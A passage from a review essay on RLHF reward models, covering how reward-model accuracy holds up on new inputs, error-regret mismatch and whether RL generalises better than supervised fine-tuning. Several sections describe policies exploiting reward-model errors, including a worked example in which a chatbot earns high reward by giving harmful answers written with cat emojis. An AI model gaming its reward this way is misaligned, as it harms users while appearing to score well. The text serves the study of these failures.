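The errors affected training, since PPO produced a better policy when Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed. To find such prompts without annotators, they devised a measure called SEAM. In its most effective version, GPT-4 writes 30 deliberately worse answers to each prompt, and the score is how far the reward model overrates them, with more weight given to answers that the policy is likely to write. Dropping the worst 20% of prompts by this measure improved the results by 4.5%, while dropping a random 20% made no significant difference.

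Lu and colleagues measured errors in the reward model's judgments of the policy's responses, which they call a "discrepancy" between the two models. Their result is a reason to distrust those judgments, but it does not estimate how often policies act against a correct judgment by the reward model.

The reward model may have done badly because the policies' answers were unfamiliar, or because the two answers in each pair were too similar. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* helps to separate these explanations. It used a strong existing reward model in place of human judges, so inconsistent annotators can't explain the results. A reward model trained on an ordinary dataset was right on 76.2% of the dataset's pairs but on only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy. Training a reward model entirely on the policy's own pairs raised accuracy on those pairs to only 66.0%. So unfamiliarity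 accounts for roughly 7 points of the 17.5-point gap, and most of the rest is probably because two responses from the same policy are hard to tell apart. Similarity should be less of a problem when counting cases where a policy contradicts its reward model, since a refusal and a list of shoplifting tips are much easier to tell apart than two samples from the same policy.

Reward models can stay accurate as the policy changes during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks with an answer key. The judge was not given the key, but the researchers could use it to check all 25,600 answers in each training run. The judge's calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, about half that of a comparison judge. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below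 the policy's true accuracy, so the policy was not learning to produce answers that the judge overrated. The conditions were close to ideal, though, because the runs were short, the policy was small and the answers could be checked.

### How an accurate reward model can permit a bad policy

A reward model's high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training can shift the policy toward the few responses that the reward model gets wrong. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) call this *error–regret mismatch* in a summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

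Their example is a chatbot that receives dangerous requests. The reward model's training data contains refusals and harmful answers, but almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. With some invented numbers:

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer, normal text | 39.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer, cat emojis | 0.5% | 0 | 1.2 |

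The reward model is wrong only about the last row, so its average error is $0.005 \times 1.2 = 0.006$. In random pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer from this data, it scores the refusal higher 98.75% of the time. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer with cat emojis, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the worst possible.

A strong enough KL penalty can prevent this. If the reference model writes the three responses in the same proportions as the training data, the optimal policy gives the emoji answer a probability of about 6% with $\beta = 0.1$ and over 99% with $\beta = 0.02$.

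Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the developer will accept a reward model with an average error of up to $\epsilon$. If a bad policy's responses make up less than $\epsilon$ of the training data, then some acceptable reward model makes that policy optimal. Collecting better data may not help, because if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with no responses in common, no dataset can cover all of them well enough. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, for example, a hundred harmful answer styles would be too many to cover. They also prove a version for training with a penalty, but the bad responses then have to be even rarer.

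These worst-case results prove that such a reward model exists, but not that training would produce it. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A real reward model might well recognise a bomb recipe with cat emojis in it, although the tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that it sometimes wouldn't.

How much protection a low average error gives depends on how far the policy has moved from the reward model's data. If $e$ is the reward model's error on a response, a standard inequality gives

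$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\,|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,[e^2]}$$

where $\chi^2$, the chi-square divergence, is zero if the policy's prompts and responses follow the same distribution as the data and grows as they diverge. In the example, the policy puts all its weight on 0.5% of the data, so $1+\chi^2$ is 200. The average squared error is 0.0072, and the bound comes to 1.2, exactly the error that the policy exploits. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits this divergence into one part due to new prompts and another due to the policy's new responses. A developer can reduce the first by collecting comparisons on the right prompts, but the second changes throughout training.

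The cat-emoji policy does what its reward model scores highest, so this is reward misspecification, not a policy acting against its reward model. The reward model is right on 98.75% of pairs in its data but wrong about every response that the policy now writes. Someone who took the 98.75% as proof that the reward model was still accurate would wrongly blame the policy for acting against it.

### Accuracy doesn't predict how well a policy learns

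A policy may learn little even from an accurate reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and compared the others' accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

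Among the best reward models, the relationship between benchmark score and policy quality can disappear or reverse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that top models with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse policies. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results across 113 reward models, but with PPO, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Policies were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark.

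*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers an explanation. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average. If the reward model ranks all the likely responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, there is almost nothing to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

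$$\left(\text{variance of the scores}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Dividing all score differences by ten doesn't change the ranking, so accuracy stays the same. But it reduces the variance by a factor of 100, which makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

The experiments agree with the theory. A perfectly accurate reward model with artificially compressed scores improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than reward models with accuracies around 60% to 75%. After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed model. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with true improvement, 0.94. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when policies trained on inaccurate rewards began to exploit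 them.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a similar reversal for reward models that write out a verdict instead of a number: the more accurate models usually trained worse policies. These models judged which of two stories was better. "Thinking" judges reasoned before choosing, while "Answer-Only" judges just named the winner. The thinking judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins) when the policies were compared at their peaks. In a separate test, a thinking judge saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the finished judge, at 82.3%.

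This result warrants caution. The final evaluator was itself an answer-only language model trained on Reddit votes. When the researchers asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only side in 42, close to chance. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the worse result. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only side's stories began with the same line, which many readers would not call good writing.

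A policy can contradict an accurate reward model simply because it never learned much from that model. Such a policy would make the same mistakes on its training prompts, so the baseline rate of contradictions on those prompts should reveal the problem.

### When "still accurate" is a fair assumption

The assumption that a reward model stays accurate on new inputs is most reasonable when the prompt is new but the task is familiar, and the two responses differ plainly in ways the reward model has often seen. Examples include comparing a polite refusal with step-by-step help for an obvious crime, or a relevant answer with an off-topic one. The best current reward models get over 95% of such cases right. Rewording the prompt can still change the result, so testing several phrasings helps. The assumption is also reasonable on tasks with checkable answers if someone has measured the reward model's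 accuracy on the policy's recent answers. It is less safe in other widely spoken languages, where a drop in accuracy of up to 10 points would be unsurprising.

Reward models can't be relied on to stay accurate on exact instructions, unusual formats or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They are even less reliable on responses from a policy that has trained for a long time against the same reward model, because that training reinforces responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. High scores on chat benchmarks are also weak evidence that a reward model can judge an agent that runs commands or edits files.

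Scoring is hardest when the context alone determines which response is better. Alice's assistant can choose between a restaurant table and a video call both before and during the pandemic. A reward model trained on her earlier choices would prefer the video call only if it took the pandemic into account when scoring. It might not, since LeVine and colleagues' reward model lost surprisingly little accuracy when its prompts were gibberish. Whether the reward model uses the context is therefore worth testing before blaming the assistant.

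## Do policies lose more than their reward models when the inputs change?

Reward models lose some accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but policies may get worse too. A policy contradicts its reward model more often if it starts making mistakes that the reward model would still score low. Testing for this requires changing the inputs for both models at once and comparing how much each gets worse.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest published test with ordinary RLHF. On most of the new inputs, the policy lost about as much performance as a system that used the reward model directly. In a 2026 study with a similar design, the policy lost more on factual accuracy but far less on safety.

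### The test by Kirk and colleagues

The test compared three systems built from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model: an SFT model, an RLHF policy trained from it using PPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. RLHF and best-of-16 use the same reward model, so best-of-16 shows how useful that model's scores are, regardless of whether a policy has learned from them.

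The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, which had been trained on machine-written instructions. They tested these models on new instructions of the same kind, on AlpacaEval (a collection drawn from several other datasets), and on instructions with several steps, such as one to summarise the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

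GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer, and a system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on new ones. On pairs of summaries that people had already compared, GPT-4 agreed with the human rater 72% of the time for Reddit posts and 66% for news, about as often as people agreed with each other.

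| Change of inputs | Ranking, before and after the change | Generalisation gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm instructions to multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

The paper plots most of these win rates without printing them. It does print the results of a small check on summaries, in which GPT-4 and human raters judged the same 25 inputs from each test set:

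| Judge | RLHF, Reddit | RLHF, news | SFT, Reddit | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 40% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

SFT lost twice as much as RLHF according to GPT-4 (32 points against 16), but RLHF lost more according to the human raters (18 points against 10). With so few inputs, chance could explain either result, so the finding that the gaps are similar depends on GPT-4's judgments on the larger test sets.

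The size of a system's gap is also informative only when compared with other systems' gaps, because the reference answers change along with the inputs. If news editors write better summaries than Reddit users do, every system's win rate will fall even if its own summaries are as good as before.

### The reward model barely got worse on news

The summarisation reward model agreed with human raters on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. Kirk and colleagues point out that people also agree with each other less often about news summaries, roughly 66% of the time compared with 70% for Reddit, so the reward model may not have got worse.

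The rough correction used above for InstructGPT's contractors supports them. It implies that a single rater disagrees with the majority 18% of the time on Reddit and 22% on news, and that the reward model matches the majority on about 91% of Reddit pairs and 88% of news pairs. The reward model's true figures are probably lower, since it and the raters are likely to make mistakes on the same pairs, but the drop from Reddit to news is small in any case.

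These pairs came from an existing dataset, and reward models tend to do worse on summaries from a policy trained against them. Best-of-16, which uses the reward model to pick among the SFT model's summaries, provides a second check. Its generalisation gap was the same as the SFT model's, so picking with the reward model helped as much on news as on Reddit. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the whole drop in best-of-16's performance came from the SFT model.

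### What the win rates imply about contradictions

In summarisation, best-of-16 beat the RLHF policy, which suggests that the policy had not learned everything its reward model could have taught it. But this was already true on Reddit posts, so the change of inputs can't be the cause. What matters is whether best-of-16's lead grew. If $B$ is its win rate and $P$ is the policy's, the growth is

$$(B_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) = (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

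The right-hand side is the policy's generalisation gap minus best-of-16's. The two gaps were similar, so best-of-16's lead barely grew, and there is no sign that moving to news made the policy depart further from its reward model.

But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The policy might contradict its reward model more on some news articles than it would on Reddit posts, and less on others.

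Another possible explanation for best-of-16's lead is that the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model, so its summaries got higher scores from the reward model than best-of-16's did, but GPT-4 disliked them. In that case, the policy was following its reward model too closely. The KL penalty probably did little to prevent this, because with $\beta = 0.05$ a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{40}$.

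Telling these explanations apart would require scoring both sets of summaries with the policy's own reward model. Kirk and colleagues plot that model's scores during training but don't report its scores for the finished policy's responses to the new inputs. They have released their code, and the AlpacaFarm models are public, so the missing measurement should be fairly easy to make.

On instruction following, the policy did better than best-of-16 throughout. When the test moved to AlpacaEval, both gained about 3.5 points in direct comparisons with the SFT model, so again neither lost more than the other. On multi-step instructions, the policy lost much less than best-of-16. The SFT model may rarely have completed every step in any of its 16 responses, so this difference doesn't mean that the reward model had become unreliable.

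In the abstract of the published version, Kirk and colleagues write that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". They base this mainly on the multi-step instructions, which are harder than the training instructions but no less familiar in wording. A later team measured how similar each test set was to the SFT model's training prompts and found the multi-step instructions slightly more similar (0.15) than the supposedly familiar test set (0.13). AlpacaEval was less similar than either (0.08).

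### Smaller models and a separate scorer

An appendix to the paper comes closer to the missing measurement because it scores summaries with a reward model. Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data roughly in half by post length, by sentiment or by forum, trained on one half and tested on both. This time the reward model chose from 64 summaries. A separate reward model, trained on comparisons from both halves, did the scoring.

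Averaged over the three splits, best-of-64 generalised better than RLHF, and RLHF generalised better than SFT. By the formula above, the RLHF policy was further behind best-of-64 on unfamiliar posts than on familiar ones. This is the only result in the paper that clearly suggests that policies lose more than their reward models.

This is weak evidence. The scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the averages for long and short posts can't be compared, though best-of-64 and RLHF can still be compared on the same posts. A more serious problem is that the small reward models were close to useless, so a policy that ignored them would lose little useful guidance. The three smallest had accuracies of 48%, 50% and 54%. Best-of-64 overtook RLHF only above 2.7 billion parameters.

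The choice of scoring model also matters. The main text describes it as a LLaMA model, but the appendix describes it as a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. If it was OPT, it came from the same model family as the reward models that picked the summaries, and the largest of those probably started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate each other's picks. That would inflate best-of-64's scores, perhaps more so on unfamiliar posts, where errors are more common.

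### A 2026 repeat with published numbers

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the instruction-following test. They started from the same AlpacaFarm SFT model and trained a new reward model on comparisons about both helpfulness and safety. The PPO policy and best-of-16 both used this reward model. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each response was at least as good as a reference answer on each of several criteria.

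On factuality, the results were as follows, with responses sampled at the ordinary level of randomness (a "temperature" of 1.0):

| Test set | SFT | PPO policy | Best-of-16 | Best-of-16's lead over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions | 74.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 60.5% | 58.9% | 62.6% | +3.7 |
| Multi-step instructions | 75.8% | 75.4% | 82.9% | +7.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 75.8% | 80.5% | 88.3% | +7.8 |

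PPO improved on the SFT model by 3.6 points on familiar instructions, but this improvement disappeared on AlpacaEval and the multi-step instructions. Using the same reward model to pick responses still helped, by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 7.1 points on the multi-step instructions. We would expect these results if the reward model still scored better answers higher but the policy no longer produced them.

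The sampling error on a change in best-of-16's lead is about 6 points either way, so the 5.7-point change on AlpacaEval could be chance, but the 9.5-point change on multi-step instructions probably isn't. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the 16 samples much more alike, the lead was 2.5 points on familiar instructions and about 5 on both AlpacaEval and the multi-step instructions. These changes are in the same direction but well within the sampling error.

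Length may also explain part of the result. Janiak and colleagues count completeness as part of factuality for instructions, which favours longer answers. The judge rated only 37% of best-of-16's multi-step answers as at least as concise as the reference, compared with 55% of the policy's. For the Reddit summaries, a separate program checked for claims that the post didn't support, and a summary that copies most of the post will easily pass that check. Only 12% of best-of-16's summaries were concise enough, compared with 54% of the policy's, so people might well have preferred the policy's summaries.

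The safety results show the opposite pattern. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, also at a temperature of 1.0.

| Source of the harmful requests | SFT | PPO policy | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | 19.5% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| BeaverTails | 58.1% | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.0% | 73.9% |

On the DataAdvisor requests, the policy was almost always safe, while best-of-16 usually gave a harmful answer, even though it used the same reward model the policy was trained with. The most likely reason is that the SFT model had seen no safety data, so often none of its 16 responses was safe. If so, more varied samples should help, and raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 did lower best-of-16's rate of harmful answers from 88% to 74%.

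The reward model may also have scored a harmful sample higher than a safe one, in which case the policy would have behaved well despite its reward model. One could check this by having the reward model score a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, so that the result no longer depends on what the SFT model happens to write.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because answers can be checked against a key. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They gave their models solutions and answers only for levels 1 to 3, the easy problems, and then gave them problems from all five levels. They trained a generator (the policy) to write solutions and an evaluator (the reward model) to score them, step by step in most experiments. The base model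 was Llemma, a language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

Leaving out the hard solutions hurt the generators' accuracy surprisingly little. The table shows their accuracy on 500 test problems of all levels after supervised fine-tuning, with one answer per problem. PRM800K and MetaMath are collections of machine-written solutions.

| Generator | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 only |
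|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7B, MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34B, PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34B, MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

To test the evaluators, Sun and colleagues had a generator write many solutions to each problem. In majority voting, the most common final answer wins. In weighted voting, each solution's vote counts in proportion to the evaluator's score for it. Weighted voting did better, and its advantage was larger on hard problems, even though the evaluator had never seen a marked solution to one. The 34B model reached 52.5% with 1,024 solutions per problem, while majority voting over 256 solutions got 46.0% at best for a generator trained on easy problems. (Some of that difference may come from the larger number of solutions.)

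Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do. The voting results don't quite establish this, because an evaluator can be more useful on hard problems without being as accurate there. Suppose 60% of the solutions to an easy problem are correct. The majority is already right, so even a perfect evaluator adds nothing. On a hard problem, suppose 30% of the solutions give the right answer and 40% share the same wrong one. An evaluator can reverse the result by giving the correct solutions just over a third more weight than those wrong ones, which a mediocre evaluator could do. Sun and colleagues chose to judge their evaluators mainly by this kind of improvement, not by how often they marked steps correctly, so it remains unclear how much accuracy the evaluators themselves lose on hard problems.

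They also trained 7B policies against the evaluators with PPO. In one version, the policy trained only on easy questions, with rewards based on the answer key. In the other, it trained on questions of all difficulty levels, and the evaluator alone graded the hard ones.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| **PRM800K** | | |
| SFT only | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PPO on easy questions | 42.0% | 14.1% |
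| PPO on all questions, with the evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| **MetaMath** | | |
| SFT only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy questions | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all questions, with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% |

With MetaMath, the last version reached 34.0% over all problems, slightly above the previous best result for reinforcement learning (33.0%), which had used training data from all levels. But nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that the test contained 262 hard problems, so with either dataset, the model trained on hard questions with the evaluator solved only two more of them than the model trained on easy questions. Another training method, iterative DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. With this method, adding the hard questions lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

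The evaluator could thus help choose among solutions to hard problems, but the policy learned little about solving them. Any contradictions between the two probably come from the policy's lack of ability. A 7B model that seldom solves hard problems produces few solutions worth reinforcing, and nothing suggests that it had learned a competing goal.

The results for programming look similar. Sun and colleagues trained Code Llama models on the introductory problems of a benchmark called APPS. For the 34B model, the share of programs that passed every test was:

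| Level | One answer | Evaluator's pick from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Interview | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Competition | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The evaluator trained only on introductory problems still helped at the higher levels, although the competition-level result amounts to three programs out of 100. The generator again lost almost nothing by training only on introductory problems. With one answer per problem, it passed 8.0% of problems overall, compared with 7.8% when trained on all levels.

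### Newer results for each side

More recent studies disagree about how well generators trained on easy problems handle hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on easy problems improve little on hard ones, and less as the difference in difficulty grows. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on easier problems fail to generalise to harder ones. But in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances improved results on hard ones with every method except plain SFT. The training method may matter as much as the change in difficulty, so the wider dispute over reinforcement learning and SFT is relevant here.

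Evaluators also differ in how well they handle new inputs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two value models, which predict how much reward an unfinished solution will earn. One was conventional, and the other was generative, meaning that it writes its estimate as text. On the mathematics problems used in training, the generative model's squared error was modestly lower than the conventional model's. On AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, its error was less than half as large. A policy's performance might therefore drop more than one evaluator's accuracy and less than another's on the same problems.

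*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which only the policy gets worse. The researchers first fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to mix two personas, each of which behaves well when a question carries one label and badly when it carries another. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with only one of the labels. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 46% to 92%, but its accuracy on the same questions with the other label fell from 44% to 0%, even though an answer key would have been equally accurate for both sets.

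## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Many experiments that compare reinforcement learning with SFT use mathematics, puzzles and games in which a program can check every answer, so only the policy can fail, as in the Gemma experiment. Few of them involve a learned reward model. They are still relevant to whether policies act against their reward models because, when the reward is certain to be right, every failure of the policy on a new input goes against the reward.

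In these experiments, reinforcement learning usually does better on new inputs than ordinary SFT, but better SFT data can close most of the gap. Policies trained with either method still fail on many new inputs.

### Rewards that stay accurate

An exact checker is a program that tests whether an answer is correct, such as by evaluating an equation. When it supplies the reward, it can also serve as the independent judge, so the reward and the judgment always match. If the stated alternative is a correct answer, the contradiction rate is the policy's failure rate. For example, a policy that solves 70% of unfamiliar problems contradicts its reward on the other 30%.

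Even an exact checker can reward the wrong thing. One that checks only final answers will reward lucky guesses, and one built for a game will make mistakes if the rules change and nobody updates it.

A high failure rate also doesn't show that the policy has a different goal. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the policy could have succeeded, and a high failure rate isn't evidence of that.

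### New rules for a familiar game

The best-known comparison comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game called GeneralPoints, the policy must combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. It earns 5 points for a correct equation and loses between 1 and 3 for a wrong or illegal one. In V-IRL, the policy follows directions through real city streets, gaining a point for each correct action and losing one for each wrong action.

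Chu and colleagues first used some SFT to teach the model the answer format, because reinforcement learning from the original model failed completely. From that checkpoint, they continued with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. They then tested the resulting models under changed conditions. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10 in training, now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the policy had learned to turn by compass direction ("northeast") and now had to use relative directions ("slightly right"). They also tried new images, with red cards instead of black ones and other cities instead of New York.

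All the scores below are for the changed inputs.

| Task | Change | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | Card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | Type of direction | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | Type of direction | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, images | Colour of cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
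| Navigation, images | City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The card scores count hands solved within a limited number of attempts. The navigation scores count single steps in the test where the type of direction changed. The last row appears to count whole routes, since its percentages match 3, 14 and 2 of the 18 routes in that row's test.

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. But in the text version of the card game, the policy still failed on 85% of hands after reinforcement learning, down only slightly from 88.5% at the starting checkpoint. These failures count as contradictions because every hand had a solution and the policy received the checker's feedback on each mistake before trying again. In text navigation, reinforcement learning helped much more, reducing the share of wrong steps from 19.2% to 8.2%.

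Many of the failures at cards probably came from a lack of ability. Every test hand contained a face card, so the policy had to calculate with numbers above 10, which it had never done in training. Reinforcement learning improved the policy's score under the new rule by 6.0 points when it had ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

One of Chu and colleagues' results looks more like a policy following the wrong rule. They started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had received too much SFT. This checkpoint got less than 1% of steps right with the new type of direction. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this, and in the failures they show, the policy kept following the training rule. The reward didn't penalise that rule, because it was still correct during training.

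The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in text navigation may have a similar cause. An episode ends when the policy runs out of attempts at a step, and the example routes begin with a turn. A policy that always turned by compass direction would fail at the first step and score close to zero, even if it could read a map well.

### What better demonstrations change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They repeated the text version of the card game with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore the instructions because they were always the same during SFT.

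To check, they gave the policy new instructions but scored it by the old rules. A policy that had lost the ability to play would fail this test too. Llama solved 68% of these hands, close to the 71% it solved with the original instructions. It solved none when scored by the rules in its prompt. In this case the policy could clearly still play the game but was following the old rules.

Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT data in two ways. They varied the instructions, so that face cards had different values in different examples, and they added worked reasoning before each answer. Llama's success rates at cards were:

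| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | New instructions, scored by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| SFT, both changes | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

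SFT with both changes did better than reinforcement learning on every test except hands of five cards. In Sokoban with renamed commands, Qwen's success rate was 0% after ordinary SFT, 97% to 100% after SFT with both changes, and 55% to 76% after reinforcement learning.

Chu and colleagues had already tried more varied SFT data, found no improvement, and concluded that SFT was the problem. But they varied the answers, by including mistakes and corrections, and kept the rule in the instructions fixed. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the variation needed to be in the instructions.

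After reinforcement learning, the policy still failed on 24% of hands when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, and on 63% of five-card hands. It scored 0% by the old rule (last column of the table), so it was following the new instructions, and these failures were most likely errors in calculation.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the SFT models were partly learning what reinforcement learning had found. They list no reinforcement learning run with varied instructions, and such a run might have done better still. They also chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average score on these same tests. Llama's reinforcement learning run on Sokoban reached only 43% on the original puzzles.

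### More examples, and more varied ones

A larger comparison had a similar result. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse.

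Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, though, so its model had trained on far more text. When Hou and colleagues used the same number of attempts for SFT, about 138,000 in total, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. SFT did better on a mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. With a newer base model, Qwen3-8B, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning scored 42.5.

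About 98,000 of the 138,000 attempts that SFT imitated had wrong final answers, which the checker would have rejected. SFT still matched reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks, so the improvement can't have come simply from learning to agree with the checker. Hou and colleagues think wrong attempts still contain useful steps, and that larger datasets include more of the rare solution methods that help with other tasks.

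Some of SFT's apparent failures may be formatting problems. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would earn about 10%. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of its responses. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar case, in which three training recipes that included SFT made Llama-3.1-8B worse on other tasks, while three that used only reinforcement learning made it better. The losses came from gibberish, which strict scoring counted as zero.

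*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also criticises the older comparisons for short training, uneven data and small or early models. It adds that many of them measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether it gained new ones. For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap with RL.

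### Why reinforcement learning changes a policy less

SFT on one task often makes a model worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task at a time and measured the average change in accuracy on the rest, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, the models learned from correct responses by the larger Llama-3.3-70B. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

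| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

After supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, the model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. When the model was trained on the same puzzles with reinforcement learning instead, its win rate rose slightly, to 42.0%.

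Reinforcement learning forgot less because it trains on responses written by the current policy, known as on-policy data. SFT also forgot much less when the model generated new training examples before each pass through the data. Removing the KL penalty, which looks like the obvious explanation, made little difference in most of these experiments.

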